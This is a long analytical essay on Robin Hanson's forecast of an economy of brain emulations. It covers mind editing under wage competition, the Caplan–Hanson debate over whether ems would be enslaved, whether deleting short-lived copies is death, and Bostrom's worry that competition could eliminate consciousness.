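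In the invented wage example, an unedited em cost 100 dollars a year to run, and employers spent 50 billion dollars a year on her kind of work. The edited em would cost 90 dollars, so she could pay the licence fee and still work for about 95 dollars, which an unedited em couldn't live on. Once the edited copies had taken the jobs, the researchers would earn 2.5 billion dollars a year. With rewards like that, many groups would compete to find the next saving.

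The commenter's arithmetic shows that one successful edit could spread quickly through an industry, because it would take only one firm to start copying the better worker. But it doesn't show how the edit would affect her. Engineers could save 10 per cent by writing better software for simulating synapses, and she wouldn't notice any difference. A tweak that made workers more cheerful and 10 per cent more productive would spread just as fast as one that made them miserable and equally productive. That speed makes Bostrom's question more urgent, because whichever mood makes workers more productive would soon become nearly universal.

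The objection is stronger against Hanson's assumption that tweaks would stay limited. If an employer could combine the thousand useful tweaks in his forecast, and each raised output by only 0.1 per cent, the em would produce about 2.7 times as much. Many tweaks would surely conflict or suit different jobs, so the real gain would be smaller, but even a limited set of small tweaks could add up to a large change.

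Hanson expects limits on editing because minds are complicated. He told Gizmodo that a mind holds a vast store of special tricks and doesn't run on a few general algorithms, so nobody could simply replace it with something cleaner. This is a good reason to doubt that researchers would soon design a new kind of worker, but they wouldn't need to. With unlimited identical test subjects, they could find useful tweaks by trial and error, just as a drug company can find a useful drug without understanding why it works.

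They would also have plenty of time, because a typical em would experience the em era as lasting a thousand years or more. McCluskey doubted that minds could stay obscure for so long, and that doubt applies to editing too. Hanson told Alexander that he was "not trying to offer any long term assurances", and limited his claim to the early em era. Apparently replying to commenters on Overcoming Bias, he said that our descendants will eventually diverge from us, and that the only question is when.

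*Technology will destroy human nature*, an essay by Kaj Sotala, gives two examples of what can happen to traits that stop being useful. Sol Spiegelman put a virus's genetic material, a strand of RNA 4,500 bases long, in a test tube where it no longer had to infect anything to be copied. After 74 generations it had shrunk to 220 bases. Fish that live in dark caves lose their sight over a few thousand years at most. Both changes came from random mutation and selection, not deliberate editing. Exact copying would protect ems from this because it introduces no mutations, but every tweak an employer tried would bring variation back.

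The fish seem a better model for ems than the RNA. The RNA only had to be copied, while an em has to do a job someone will pay for. Cave fish lose their eyes but can still swim, feed and breed. An em economy would have little use for sexual desire or the wish to raise children, so those might fade first, as Hanson half expects. It would still need people who could explain a problem to a colleague, notice that a client was lying or calm a quarrel.

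Hanson thinks the most entrenched features of human minds would last longest, including those that support social life and those that serve as shared standards. Shared standards are hard for one person to abandon. If everyone in an office joked, removing one worker's sense of humour would make her harder to work with, as removing her English would. But Hanson also expects employers to copy whole teams whose members mostly socialise with one another. An employer could therefore edit every member of a team at once, give the edited team and an unedited one the same job, and copy whichever team finished it at lower cost.

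## Would emulated workers be free or enslaved?

An employer could edit a whole team of ems only if the ems had no power to refuse, and Bryan Caplan expects that most would have none. He and Hanson argued about this on their blogs through June and July 2016. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson concluded that the underlying issue was whether competition rewards slavery.

Hanson's and Caplan's positions are slightly closer than their exchange suggests. Hanson reported Caplan as saying that all ems would be slaves with no human personality. Caplan replied that a large majority would be "effectively slaves with little human personality". Hanson said he had never claimed that no ems would be slaves, only that there was no good reason to expect that most would be. Even a small share would be many people. If 0.3 per cent of a trillion ems were slaves, the proportion Hanson gives for the world today,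 there would be three billion of them.

### Caplan's argument

Caplan thinks human empathy evolved to help humans cooperate with one another, so most people wouldn't see ems as human or recognize them as human in law. He expects people to treat ems worse than they treat other mammals, and gives video game characters as the closest comparison.

The humans who owned the first ems would also choose which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in. If neither law nor conscience restrained them, they would do whatever paid best.

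Caplan thinks slavery would usually be most profitable, because he sees only one selfish reason to treat a worker better than a slave, which is that the owner doesn't know how much she can produce. Suppose an owner has a hundred workers of unknown ability and threatens to kill everyone whose output falls below the 90th percentile. He would have to kill ninety of them, most of whom were doing their best. If he sets the quota low enough for the weakest to meet, the strongest can slack off. Caplan says this is why real slave owners often added cash and better treatment to their threats.

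Caplan thinks copying would remove the problem. An owner could make a few dozen copies of a worker, give them "life-or-death incentives to excel", see what they achieved, and threaten every later copy with torture for achieving less. He sees little risk of rebellion, since owners would also pick docile people to copy, and he thinks growth would only make it more expensive to treat workers kindly.

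He doesn't find this prospect terrible, because he doubts that ems would be conscious. If they weren't, he says, they would suffer no more than paper in a shredder. But his case, like the wage argument, doesn't depend on whether ems would feel anything.

### Four ways to control a person

After Caplan told him to read the literature on slavery, Hanson published a quick review, *The Future of Slavery*. It treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as three separate property rights. A slave is someone whose rights all belong to somebody else, but owners have divided them in different ways.

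| Package | Actions | Pain | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control (galley rowers, miners, cotton pickers) | The owner directs nearly everything | The owner threatens it constantly and often inflicts it | The owner takes it |
| Mixed control (household slaves, artisans) | The worker decides many details | The owner rarely uses it | The worker keeps some, and may eventually buy her freedom |
| Debt (many town slaves in the American South, sharecroppers) | The worker mostly chooses her own job and home | The creditor keeps it for rare cases | The worker owes a fixed sum, a share, or both |
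| Ransom | The worker or her associates buy the rights back | As under debt, if she still owes money | Often turns into a debt to someone better placed to collect it |

Hanson says slave owners used full control for simple work that they could easily watch. They tended to choose mixed control where a job needed judgement, attention or initiative, or where the slave could easily escape or do damage. He thinks full control would suit only a few em jobs, because most would be complex. For the rest, he says, "Debt should be good enough."

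Debt may be less different from slavery than Hanson suggests. In the same review he says that most of today's slaves are in some form of debt bondage, and that an arrangement is more slave-like the harder it is to change jobs. An em who earns 110 dollars a year and costs 100 to run will never pay off a debt if the interest is more than 10 dollars a year. Whether she is free then depends on whether the law lets her take the debt to another employer. Hanson's forecast that few ems would be slaves therefore depends partly on decent contract law for ems in debt.

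### Hansen's corrections

Hanson also said that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common. He said they made up about 10 per cent of the population in the Roman Empire and the US South, compared with 0.3 per cent of the world's population today, and that foragers kept no slaves.

The economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, called Hanson's figure of 10 per cent for the South incorrect. Slaves made up 57 per cent of the population in South Carolina and 25 per cent in Tennessee, which he gives as the minimum. The 1860 census supports his main point, since slaves were about a third of the population of the fifteen slave states, though a few border states, such as Missouri, had a smaller share than Tennessee. Slaves were nearly 13 per cent of the whole United States population, which may be where Hanson's figure came from.

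His other two figures are better supported. Historians commonly estimate that around 10 per cent of the Roman Empire's population was enslaved, with a much higher share in Italy, though the evidence is limited. For the present, the International Labour Organization and its partners estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021, about 0.35 per cent of the world's population. Adding forced marriage brings their total to nearly 50 million, or a little over 0.6 per cent.

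Hansen also objected that Hanson had played down the sexual abuse of slaves on the ground that white men fathered only 1 or 2 per cent of slave babies. Hansen answered that nobody knows the true figure, and that as many as 10 per cent of former slaves told black interviewers that their father was white. He knew of no historian who equates indentured servitude with slavery, as Hanson seemed to. Hanson had suggested that failures in credit markets might explain why Southern owners didn't turn slaves into debtors, but Hansen replied that the South had well-developed credit markets for buying slaves. That leaves the explanation Hanson himself thought more plausible, that full control was especially productive on plantations.

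The corrections matter because Hanson concluded that ancient society "never got close" to enslaving everyone. Some modern societies did get close, including Jamaica and Saint-Domingue (now Haiti), where nearly nine in ten people were slaves in the late eighteenth century. Planters there worked people to death and bought replacements from the slave ships. Hanson notes the same pattern elsewhere, and says American owners took more care to keep their slaves alive once the law banned imports. An em's owner could replace her with a file transfer, so his position would be closer to the Jamaican planter's than to the American owner's.

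These were mostly sugar islands, though, where an overseer could see whether a worker was cutting cane. Their history shows that a mostly enslaved economy is possible, but it is weak evidence about whether lawyers and engineers would work well in one.

### Does fear work on an engineer?

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson says that employers rarely use pain today, and infers that pain isn't much use in advanced jobs. Caplan pointed out in his first critique on Econlib that this proves little, since a free worker whose boss hurt her would quit. The studies of motivation that Hanson relies on mostly cover people who can leave. Hanson asked who thinks torture would make the world's most productive people more productive in the long run. Caplan answered that he does, if those people aren't free to quit.

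His main example is the Soviet atomic bomb. Stalin's scientists feared execution if they failed, they couldn't flee, and they delivered a bomb quickly. The case shows that frightened people can do difficult, creative work, which is more than Hanson's argument allows. It is weaker evidence that fear improved their work. The Soviet crash programme began in 1945 and took about four years, using a stolen American design. The Americans had taken about three years with no design to copy, and their scientists could resign, as the physicist Joseph Rotblat did in 1944. Stalin also gave the successful scientists prizes, cars and country houses, so the programme looks more like Hanson's mixed package than his full one.

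Caplan explained the low output of Soviet and Nazi labour camps by saying that their purpose was to crush enemies. American slavery is a better test because its owners wanted profit. Econlib reports that Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman claimed in *Time on the Cross* (1974) that slave plantations were 40 per cent more efficient than free Northern farms. Econlib's *Jeff Hummel on the Wealth of Slaves and Slave Owners* describes a more modest consensus among economic historians, that slavery slightly raised the output of cotton and other products. Owners got the extra output by forcing people to work longer and harder than they would have chosen to, so output could rise while total welfare fell. The economists Hoyt Bleakley and Paul Rhode compared land on either side of the 1860 border between free and slave states and found lower farm values and less intensive farming on the slave side, according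 to a Hoover Institution summary.

Hanson once made a point that supports Caplan. In *Self-Control Is Slavery*, he noted that factory-like methods could have made farming far more productive for centuries, yet it took slaves to put them into practice. Free people, it seems, won't always accept the discipline that would make them most productive. But Hanson expects employers to copy workaholics, who would discipline themselves.

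A reader of Caplan's posts argued that an owner must do at least as well as an employer, because an owner can offer the same rewards and also make threats. This would be right if having the power to threaten did no harm, but another reader's experience suggests that it can. He had employed a prisoner on day release, who could be sent back to jail over any complaint and so never dared to disagree with him. The man was more productive when he later returned as a free worker. This is only one anecdote, but the mechanism is believable. An engineer who expects torture for mistakes has a strong reason to hide them, and an owner with complete power over her can't easily convince her that he won't use it.

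Caplan's test copies would help with only part of this. They would show what a worker can do at her best on a known task, but a litigator's next case may be harder than the one she was tested on. The owner could give some cases to two copies separately and compare the results. Doing this for one case in fifty would add only 2 per cent to his costs. But he would still need to judge which brief was better, and he would learn nothing from the comparison if both copies had privately decided to coast, since copies of one person are unusually likely to make the same decision.

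Ems' speed would also make it hard for human owners to oversee them. Peter McCluskey, commenting under Caplan's post, imagined an owner who checked on his workers once a day. Ordinary ems would go three or four of their own years between inspections, about as long as the longest sea voyages of past centuries, and the fastest managers would go millennia. The real overseers would have to be other ems. McCluskey thought em managers would feel for their workers as human managers do, and that a company that waited for its human owners to make decisions would lose to one that didn't.

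### What an owner would gain

At subsistence wages, owning a worker might be worth very little. Hanson's review doesn't make this point, but a reader does in the comments below it, drawing on a theory associated with the economist Evsey Domar that slavery has no purpose where free workers already earn barely enough to live. If an em earned 0.1 per cent more than her running costs, a monitoring program costing 0.1 per cent of those running costs would use up her owner's entire profit.

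The table shows how far the output of the invented em, who costs 100 dollars a year to run, would have to fall to cancel her owner's advantage over someone who hired a free em. The owner is assumed to pay nothing beyond her running cost and to spend nothing on guards.

| Free em's yearly wage | Owner saves | Fall in output that cancels the saving |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $49,900 | 99.8% |
| $5,000 | $4,900 | 98% |
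| $150 | $50 | 33% |
| $110 | $10 | 9% |
| $101 | $1 | 1% |

In the case at the bottom of the table, slavery would be unprofitable if the slave were even slightly resentful, if customers slightly preferred goods made by free ems, or if owners faced a modest fine. An owner could also cut a slave's leisure. If she worked 12 hours a day, slept for 8 and relaxed for 4, cutting the 4 hours would save a sixth of her running cost. But a free em would be under pressure to give up those hours too, which is why Bostrom thought it might hardly matter whether such workers were slaves.

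That reassurance is bleak, and it doesn't cover owners who use pain to make ems work harder. If terror raised output by 5 per cent, such an owner could undercut any employer of free ems at every wage in the table.

### Would they be docile?

Caplan expects owners to need much less terror because they can copy people who would obey without it. He notes that American slaveholders sent rebellious slaves to "breakers", and thinks emulation would get the same result faster.

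Hanson found no research on docility among slaves, so he turned to personality psychology, which groups docility with passivity. Passive people tend to be more neurotic, somewhat more agreeable and less open to new ideas, and of these traits only agreeableness goes with higher productivity in most jobs. *Do personality traits affect productivity?* (Cubel, Nuevo-Chiquero and colleagues, 2016) supports the link between neuroticism and lower productivity. In its laboratory experiment, more neurotic subjects did worse at a task that required real effort, and more conscientious subjects did better.

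But these are averages, and an employer needs only a few exceptions. Slave prices also suggest that buyers valued something close to docility. Econlib reports that a skilled blacksmith sold for 55 per cent more than a prime field hand, while a disabled or unreliable slave could sell for up to 65 per cent less. Hanson lists a guarantee against running away among the things that raised a slave's price.

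Hanson made his best reply on 28 July, in an addition to *My Caplan Turing Test*. He argued that owners would put docility above every other quality only if rebellion were frequent and expensive, in which case slaves would cost more than free workers. If owners avoided rebellion by choosing extremely docile people, they would lose creativity, initiative and the ability to persuade others. Either way, free labour would have an advantage.

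The reply works if docility and talent rarely occur together. If even one brilliant engineer is also happy to take orders, her copies could fill the jobs, and Hanson admits that a single enslaved em could supply a whole sector. But her owner would then have no reason to hurt her, and little reason to own her, because she would do the same work for subsistence pay. Caplan's predictions that ems would be docile and that they would be terrorized therefore fit together badly, since docile ems would work without terror.

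### Who would agree to be scanned?

Hanson also gives a reason to doubt that the first ems would be enslaved. Because the first scans would destroy the brain, the people scanned would either have to volunteer, believing that ems are human and expecting decent treatment, or be killed against their will. They would be successful professionals at the height of their careers, in a world where slavery is illegal.

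Hanson makes the same case with a story in *Imagine A Mars Boom*. Mars turns out to hold an immensely valuable material, and companies compete to send a thousand of the world's best workers on a one-way trip to extract it. Many people on Earth think of Martians as aliens with no moral claims. Hanson thinks the workers would still go as free people, and probably as rich celebrities, since nobody that good would volunteer to be a slave.

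The argument casts some doubt on Caplan's first premise, because the more widely people believe that an em is a mere machine, the fewer will die to become one. It also applies to the period when slavery would be most tempting, while wages were still far above running costs.

But it protects the volunteers better than it protects their copies. A thief with one stolen file could set up a slave workforce in any country that allowed it, whereas a Martian can be in only one place. Hanson expects companies to move on quickly from professionals to the most promising young children, who can't bargain for themselves. He also admits that attitudes to slavery might change, and ems running at high speed would have centuries of experience in which that could happen.

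Hanson is right, then, that whether ems would be enslaved depends more on productivity than on sympathy. If slaves did complex work worse than free ems, a country that allowed slavery would gain little from it, and most ems could be free even if Caplan is right about public indifference. If slaves did it even slightly better, a single country that allowed slavery could undercut all the others. The evidence favours Hanson for work that is hard to measure and Caplan for work that is easy to measure. Hanson expects most em jobs to be hard to measure, but he also expects spurs to do most of the work, in short tasks that an employer can give repeatedly to identical workers and compare. For many of those tasks, an owner could learn nearly everything he wanted to know from Caplan's test copies.

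## Is switching off a short-lived copy a death?

At nine in the morning, an em who checks contracts copies herself. The copy spends an hour reading a lease, finds two mistakes and writes a report. At ten, her employer deletes the copy. The original, who spent the hour in a meeting, reads the report but will never have the copy's memory of reading the lease.

Hanson expects copies like this one to do most of the work in an em economy. The copy began her hour with everything the original had, including a childhood, a husband and a half-written novel. Two minds ran between nine and ten, and one ran afterwards. Whether somebody died depends on what makes someone the same person over time, which philosophers call the problem of personal identity.

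### What ended at ten o'clock

| View | What it holds | What happened at ten |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily continuity | A person continues as long as her body, or enough of her brain, keeps working | A separate person died, one hour old |
| Causal continuity | A person continues as long as each state of her mind directly produces the next | A stream of thought stopped and nothing followed from it |
| Psychological continuity | A person continues as long as later states inherit memories, plans and character from earlier ones | Disputed, because the em had two successors at nine |
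| Parfit's view | Identity is not what matters; psychological connection is, and it comes in degrees | Very little of what matters disappeared |

An em's nearest equivalent to a body is the computer that runs it, and the copy had her own. But on a strict bodily view, an em would also die whenever she moved to another machine, which is how Hanson expects ems to travel, and the human original would have died in the scanner. Anyone who holds this view will object to the em economy even if it never used spurs. The causal view lets an em change machines, but it still treats the copy's end as serious, because her last thought at ten leads to no further thought.

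The psychological view gives no clear answer, though it might look friendlier to Hanson. At one minute past nine, both ems remember the same breakfast and have the same plans, so each has an equal claim to be the woman who ate it. But one person can't be identical to two different people. Some philosophers conclude that she stops existing when she divides, even if she made the copy only for an hour's work. David Lewis proposed that there had been two people all along, sharing one life until the copying, which would make the copy decades old when she died. A third possibility is that the em was one person running in two places, so nobody died and she lost only an hour.

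The philosopher Derek Parfit thought people were asking the wrong question. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he described sleeping pills that let him stay awake for an hour but left him with no memory of the second half. During that half hour he was psychologically continuous with his past self, but not with the man who would wake up in his bed. If he solved a problem then, he would have to write himself a letter about it, much as the spur writes a report on the lease.

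Parfit also imagined a machine that builds a perfect replica of a traveller on Mars but damages the heart of the original on Earth, who will die in a few days. He argued that the dying man's relation to his replica contains nearly everything that matters in ordinary survival. He doubted he would ever completely lose the intuition against this, which most readers share. But the hour-old copy has diverged from her original much less than the traveller has from his replica.

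If connection comes in degrees, deletion gets worse as copies grow apart. For an em with fifty years of memories, one hour is about one part in 438,000 of her life. A copy who spent two years on a lawsuit would have added 4 per cent to her memories, and she might have changed her opinions and made friends the original had never met. A law would have to draw the line somewhere. In the discussion *Superintelligence 18*, one commenter proposed treating all the copies of a person as a single "citizen unit" that could end its own members. Another asked how the law would decide which members the unit could kill, since being a copy "isn't a yes or no thing". Hanson leaves open whether an em's identity fades gradually or breaks suddenly as copies diverge.

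### The forgotten party

Hanson's answer starts from something humans already do. Hanson, in *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, a TED talk, asks the audience to imagine taking a drug at the start of a party that will stop them remembering it. Towards the end of the evening, a guest could think that she was about to die, because the person who woke up tomorrow would know nothing of tonight. Or she could think that she would carry on as usual and just wouldn't remember. He says a short-lived copy has the same choice. She can see herself as a creature with a short life, or as part of a larger creature who won't remember this part. Hanson predicts that ems will take the second attitude. The comparison, which goes back to his 1994 paper, provides the title of his blog essay *Is Forgotten Party Death?*

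The party differs from the deletion because the guest continues into the next day. She wakes up in the same body, with sore feet and perhaps an angry message from someone she insulted, whereas the copy at ten o'clock has no next day of that kind.

Suppose the em reads the lease herself, without making a copy, and at ten the computer restores her to the state it saved at nine. She would probably call this forgetting. Yet the computer has run the same calculations as it would with a copy, an hour with the lease and a day that continues from nine o'clock. The only difference is that it ran them one after the other instead of side by side. If the rewind is forgetting, it is hard to see why running both at once would make it a death.

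Someone who believes in causal continuity can reply that the rewind kills too, because the rest of the day follows from the saved file and not from the mind that read the lease. But then the rewind matters far more than the party drug, even if both leave a person with exactly the same memories. I find no argument in Hanson's talk that would force such a person to abandon their view, but this implication is hard to accept.

 

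Hanson's comparison to forgetting also requires someone who lives on and forgets. An employer could store a file of a rested, well-prepared worker and run a fresh copy for each job, for years, with no original living alongside. Every copy would start from the same moment with the same half-written novel, and none would ever finish it. A copy could still think of herself as part of her clan, but clan members who have lived apart for decades don't carry on her life the way the original did in the first case.

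### Casual death

Bostrom discusses switching off copies in *Superintelligence* under the heading "Voluntary slavery, casual death". He thinks employers would often find it convenient to copy an em and later turn the copy off, which the organiser of the reading group summarised as "in a sense killing a person". Bostrom adds that very short lives might suit some jobs best for other reasons. One is fatigue, since a rested copy can take over from a tired one.

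An employer could use short-lived copies without erasing them. Hanson estimates that ems could afford to save an archive copy of themselves at least every five minutes of their own time, so saving the contract checker's state at ten o'clock should be cheap. A stored copy is more like a patient under anaesthetic than a corpse, provided there is some prospect of her being woken. Without that prospect, storage may differ little from deletion, and the archive would grow with every task.

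A commenter in *Superintelligence 18* suggested adding one copy's memories to another's, which would be "not killing, but re-merging", though he didn't know whether it was feasible. On the psychological view, this would remove most of the loss. But an original with a thousand copies, each working ten hours a day, would have to absorb 10,000 hours of memories every day.

### What the ems' agreement would prove

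Because spurs (short-lived copies) are cheaper, ems who refused to make them would lose most jobs to those who did, and employers would copy the ems who thought of a spur's end as forgetting. Eventually nearly every em would sincerely believe that deletion was harmless.

If ems were selected for accepting deletion, their acceptance would be very weak evidence that it was harmless. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that deletion harms the copy. If selection ensures that 99 per cent of ems accept deletion whether or not it harms them, hearing one accept it leaves that estimate unchanged. Without selection, acceptance might be useful evidence. If 80 per cent of people would accept deletion if it were harmless, but only 20 per cent would if it were harmful, one person's acceptance would raise the observer's estimate that it was harmless to 80 per cent.

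Even the first ems' views would not be neutral evidence, since few people would volunteer for a destructive scan unless they already thought a copy could be them.

Hanson predicts the ems' attitude because it would help them get along, and he doesn't present it as proof that they are right. If the owners of capital chose ems' moods for profit, as Bostrom supposes, they would have the same reason to choose the most profitable beliefs about death, since an em who dreads being switched off is unlikely to work carefully as the time approaches.

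The egoists who would agree most readily to copying, because they care little about their copies, might also make the worst spurs. A copy of an egoist is also an egoist, so when she discovers that she is the one with an hour to live, the original's survival doesn't comfort her. Remembering that she agreed doesn't help either, because she expected somebody else to be deleted. Employers would do better with people who see their copies as themselves, which is the attitude Hanson forecasts.

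A defender of the ems can answer that a preference's origin doesn't discredit it. If someone loves mountains because she grew up among them, a holiday in the Alps is still good for her. Our dread of death also comes from selection, because animals that didn't avoid dying left fewer descendants. If selection makes the ems' calm suspect, it makes our dread suspect too.

Deferring to an em's own attitudes works well for preferences but not for beliefs. She is the best authority on whether she wants to continue, and if a person's good consists in getting what she wants, deleting a short-lived copy who is content to end takes nothing from her. But her belief that nothing of value disappears when she does could be false however calmly she states it, and its usefulness to her employer has no bearing on its truth. Our own belief that death is terrible could also be false however strongly we feel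 it, so both sides need arguments that don't rest on how anyone feels.

Nagel (1970), in *Death*, gives a reason to distrust contentment. He imagines an intelligent adult whom a brain injury reduces to the condition of a contented infant. The man doesn't mind, but Nagel thinks he has suffered a terrible misfortune because of the life he would otherwise have had. The example fits an em whose employer edited her to stop caring about deletion, since the edit took away something she had wanted. It fits less well if the people who wanted to live on were never copied, because then no one removed that desire from the ems who were.

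A spur who doesn't fear death may still have something to lose. The online essay *my attitude towards death* distinguishes two reasons for wanting to avoid death, fearing death and loving life, which feel very different to its author. Selection for calm spurs would remove the fear but might leave the love of life untouched. A spur who loved her life would then be switched off at ten without protest, and whether she lost anything would depend on whether the original's afternoon counted as hers.

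### An economy of one-hour lives

Suppose a trillion ems are running at Hanson's typical speed of a thousand times human, and nine in ten are spurs on tasks that take them an hour of subjective time. Each spur lasts 3.6 seconds of real time, so the economy ends about 900 trillion of them every hour. By a common estimate, about 117 billion humans have ever been born. If each deletion were as bad as an ordinary human death, the em economy would be a far worse catastrophe than any in history, and no amount of virtual luxury would make up for it, but if each were no worse than forgetting an hour, it might involve very few deaths.

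Calling the deletions deaths doesn't yet show how bad they are, so even with a gap that large, a small chance that the first view is right doesn't settle the matter. Epicurus and his followers held that being dead can't be bad for the person who is dead, since she no longer exists to feel anything. Sušnik's *Death as a fact of life* defends a version of this, in which death never harms the one who dies but always affects the value of her life. Applying this to the spur raises the identity question again, because her life was very short if it was only the hour, but losing one hour hardly changes it if it was the em's whole life.

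Nagel answered the Epicureans that death is bad because it deprives us of more life. The copy loses perhaps a century of her own time if the alternative is letting her continue. But her employer would never have made her on those terms, and she loses nothing by living a pleasant hour rather than never existing. Her hardware also goes straight to another copy, so ems live the same total number of hours, divided among more copies.

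That last argument is too broad on its own, because it would also excuse killing a human and replacing her with an equally happy stranger. Killing her would cut off her plans and leave her family grieving for someone the stranger can't replace. When the contract checker's copy ends, however, the original still has her husband and can still finish the novel, and only an hour of thoughts about a lease is lost. Ending a brief spur therefore seems much less serious than an ordinary death, as long as her original is still running. That defence mostly fails for a copy made from a stored file with no living original, or for one who has spent two years on a case. An em economy built from such spurs would be much easier to defend than one built from the other kinds of copy, even if wages and the number of deletions were the same.

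But a miserable hour with the lease would still have been miserable even if nobody remembered it at ten. A commenter on Overcoming Bias pointed out that if only memories of experiences counted, nothing would count in the end, because everyone dies and all memories are lost. Since spurs would live most of the hours in Hanson's economy, its value would depend far more on what those hours were like than on the holidays their originals remembered.

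## Could competition produce an economy with no one conscious in it?

Spending an hour checking a lease can be good or bad for a copy only if she feels something while doing it. Here, a being is conscious if it has experiences, so that pain or boredom feels like something to it. Bostrom worried that competition might not only worsen ems' experiences but end them altogether, leaving an economy that kept growing and inventing with no one conscious in it.

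### How a mind could outsource itself

Bostrom's 2004 scenario "The Mindless Outsourcers" begins when researchers learn to separate uploaded minds into modules that each do one mental job, and to connect modules from different minds. Modules that follow a common standard earn more because they can work with more partners, and some modules specialise in translating between rival standards. Uploads then rent modules for more and more mental jobs, and finally rent a certified "executive-module" that scans their goals and runs their lives. Uploads who still do all their own thinking are like people who knit their own cardigans, and they lose their work to those who outsource it.

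Bostrom thought it made no fundamental moral difference whether a mind ran on neurons or silicon. He worried that competition might leave only structures much larger or much smaller than a mind. We don't usually think that a company has feelings beyond those of the people in it, or that a surgeon wrongs the piece of brain she removes to cure epilepsy. A world containing only such structures might therefore contain nobody whose welfare mattered, however clever the structures were.

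He used the argument again in *Superintelligence*, under the heading "Unconscious outsourcers?", and called the result "a Disneyland with no children", a phrase that became famous. The book keeps the paper's hedges and presents a society with no conscious members as an extreme case.

The summary in *Superintelligence 18* lists two worries from this part of the book. Minds that outsource their thinking might become less distinct as individuals, and minds might stop being conscious if consciousness wasn't the most effective way to earn a wage. Either could happen without the other. An em who rented software to do all her arithmetic would presumably stay as conscious as an accountant who uses a calculator. An em could also lose her experiences without outsourcing any of her thinking, if engineers replaced parts of her brain with cheaper software.

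### Would consciousness be worth paying for?

Competition would remove consciousness from the economy only if unconscious workers could do the work and cost less than conscious ones, and neither condition is obviously true.

Outsourcing has its own costs. Suppose the em who costs 100 dollars a year to run spends 10 dollars of that on arithmetic, and a module would do the same sums for 1 dollar. If explaining the problems and checking the answers costs 3 dollars, she saves 6. But if she wants help deciding which clients to trust, explaining everything she knows about them might cost more than making the decision herself. The economist Ronald Coase used similar reasoning to explain why companies employ people when they could buy every service from outsiders, and Bostrom's paper cites his work as background.

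Bostrom admits that the most efficient arrangement might be bundles of abilities about the size of a human mind. A mathematics module might work well only with the language module it developed alongside, and standardisation might be almost unworkable. But he sees no compelling reason to be confident of this. The human mind's design may be best only within the limits of biological brains, which nobody can copy in parts or join together with fast cables.

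Even a worker whose mind was kept whole might not need to be conscious. People drive familiar routes while thinking about something else, and some patients with damage to the visual cortex can point to objects they say they can't see. Software already does much of the work that once required a conscious person, and few people think a spreadsheet has experiences.

Evolution provides the best evidence against the idea that competition would eliminate consciousness. The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight and uses about 20 per cent of its energy, so if consciousness used much of that energy and did nothing useful, natural selection should have favoured people who lacked it. Consciousness may therefore be useful, or it may be a by-product of some kind of thinking that is. Either way, it would survive as long as employers needed that kind of thinking and had no cheaper way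 to get it. But Bostrom's point about brains still applies, because evolution could only choose among designs that neurons could carry out.

He also considered whether conscious minds might survive because consciousness signals other good qualities, and doubted it for the same reasons he doubted that play would survive as a signal. Consciousness seems an especially poor signal, since nobody can see it. An employer sees wit, warmth and sound judgement, and a mind that showed these without feeling anything would make the same impression.

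Ems could stop being conscious without anyone noticing. A cost-saving change that also ended an em's experiences would spread through an industry as fast as any other, provided the em worked as well as before and still said she felt fine.

### Hanson on cutting out self-awareness

In a comment on Caplan's first critique of *The Age of Em*, a reader named Tom West called it almost ridiculous that people could emulate a whole brain without knowing how to suppress its self-awareness. He wrote that employers would keep the intellect and remove the rest, and would then have no trouble motivating ems and no reason to fear them. Hanson replied on Econlib that "we don't know of a 'self-awareness' part of brains" that someone could cut out while the rest kept working.

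West agreed, but said that we are also nowhere near whole brain emulation, and that he couldn't imagine getting there without a vastly better understanding of every component. He was probably wrong about this, or at least at odds with the technical proposal, which is to copy the parts without understanding the whole. His stronger argument was that with unlimited copies to experiment on, researchers could eventually learn far more about self-awareness than we know now.

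Hanson expects employers to repair and repurpose old minds. Such repairs would tend to preserve consciousness if it depends on how the existing parts fit together. He added on Overcoming Bias that he couldn't see "thoughtless workers being the most productive in the early em era".

Hanson's replies work better against removing self-awareness from ems than against outsourcing their mental functions. An engineer would have to find self-awareness to remove it, but could replace an em's arithmetic with a better calculator, and then replace other functions one by one, without ever learning which of them made the em conscious. Hanson's replies do apply to Bostrom's version of outsourcing, in which the modules come from uploaded brains and somebody has to separate them cleanly. They don't apply if programmers write the modules from scratch, but that would be ordinary AI, which Hanson assumes is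 still far from human ability during the age of em.

### Life in the patterns of trade

In *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (Slate Star Codex, 2014), Alexander had already tried to find some hope in the worst case. He was pretty sure that brutal competition among minds that could edit themselves would eliminate everything that wasn't directly profitable. He read Bostrom as agreeing, despite some hedging, and as adding consciousness to the list of things at risk.

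He imagined that the agents left at the end would be tiny, extremely fast and almost entirely automatic, and that the economy would in effect have become a new kind of matter. An observer who captured a cubic metre of them would find it hopeless to follow each one and would look for general laws, as a physicist does with a gas.

Alexander suggested that patterns of trade might form organisms, as matter does. His model was Conway's Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. Some patterns in the grid move about, and programmers have built patterns that copy themselves. If patterns of trade could also copy themselves, with occasional errors, they might evolve and eventually think. The agents doing the trading would not notice, and none would do anything unprofitable, just as the molecules in a cat behave like ordinary molecules. The new creatures might study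 the economy as we study physics and never learn that it was an economy.

He also thought that the economy as a whole might come to resemble a brain, much as an ant colony behaves more like an organism than a single ant does. If the agents controlled every detail of this brain-like central planner, he expected them to strip it down too. A planner that emerged from grudging compromises might have more freedom.

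Alexander said the post fell into "total crackpottery" after the halfway mark, and called its message a very faint glimmer of hope. That hope depends on an unusual view of what can be conscious. Matt Skene, commenting on another of Caplan's posts, described the philosopher Ned Block's example of a robot whose brain consists of everyone in China, each pressing buttons in response to radio signals to copy the activity of a neuron. Block thought it strange to suppose that this would create a mind. Anyone who agrees with him should not expect patterns of trade to be conscious either. But rejecting Block's view also gives a reason to doubt Bostrom's scenario, because a set of rented modules exchanging signals might be conscious as a whole even if no single module was.

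### Firms that trade only with firms

In his review of *The Age of Em*, Alexander used a company that makes batteries for electric cars to illustrate how business could lead to an economy with no one conscious in it. He took the idea from the philosopher Nick Land, though he warned that he might be misreading Land. At first, the company's inventor wants to improve the world, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its batteries end up in a car that takes a child to football practice. The company then replaces the workers with robots, the inventor with a search program and the chief executive with a business-running algorithm. Each change makes it more profitable. Then an automated fund buys the shares, and the customers become other automated companies that need batteries for their lorries.

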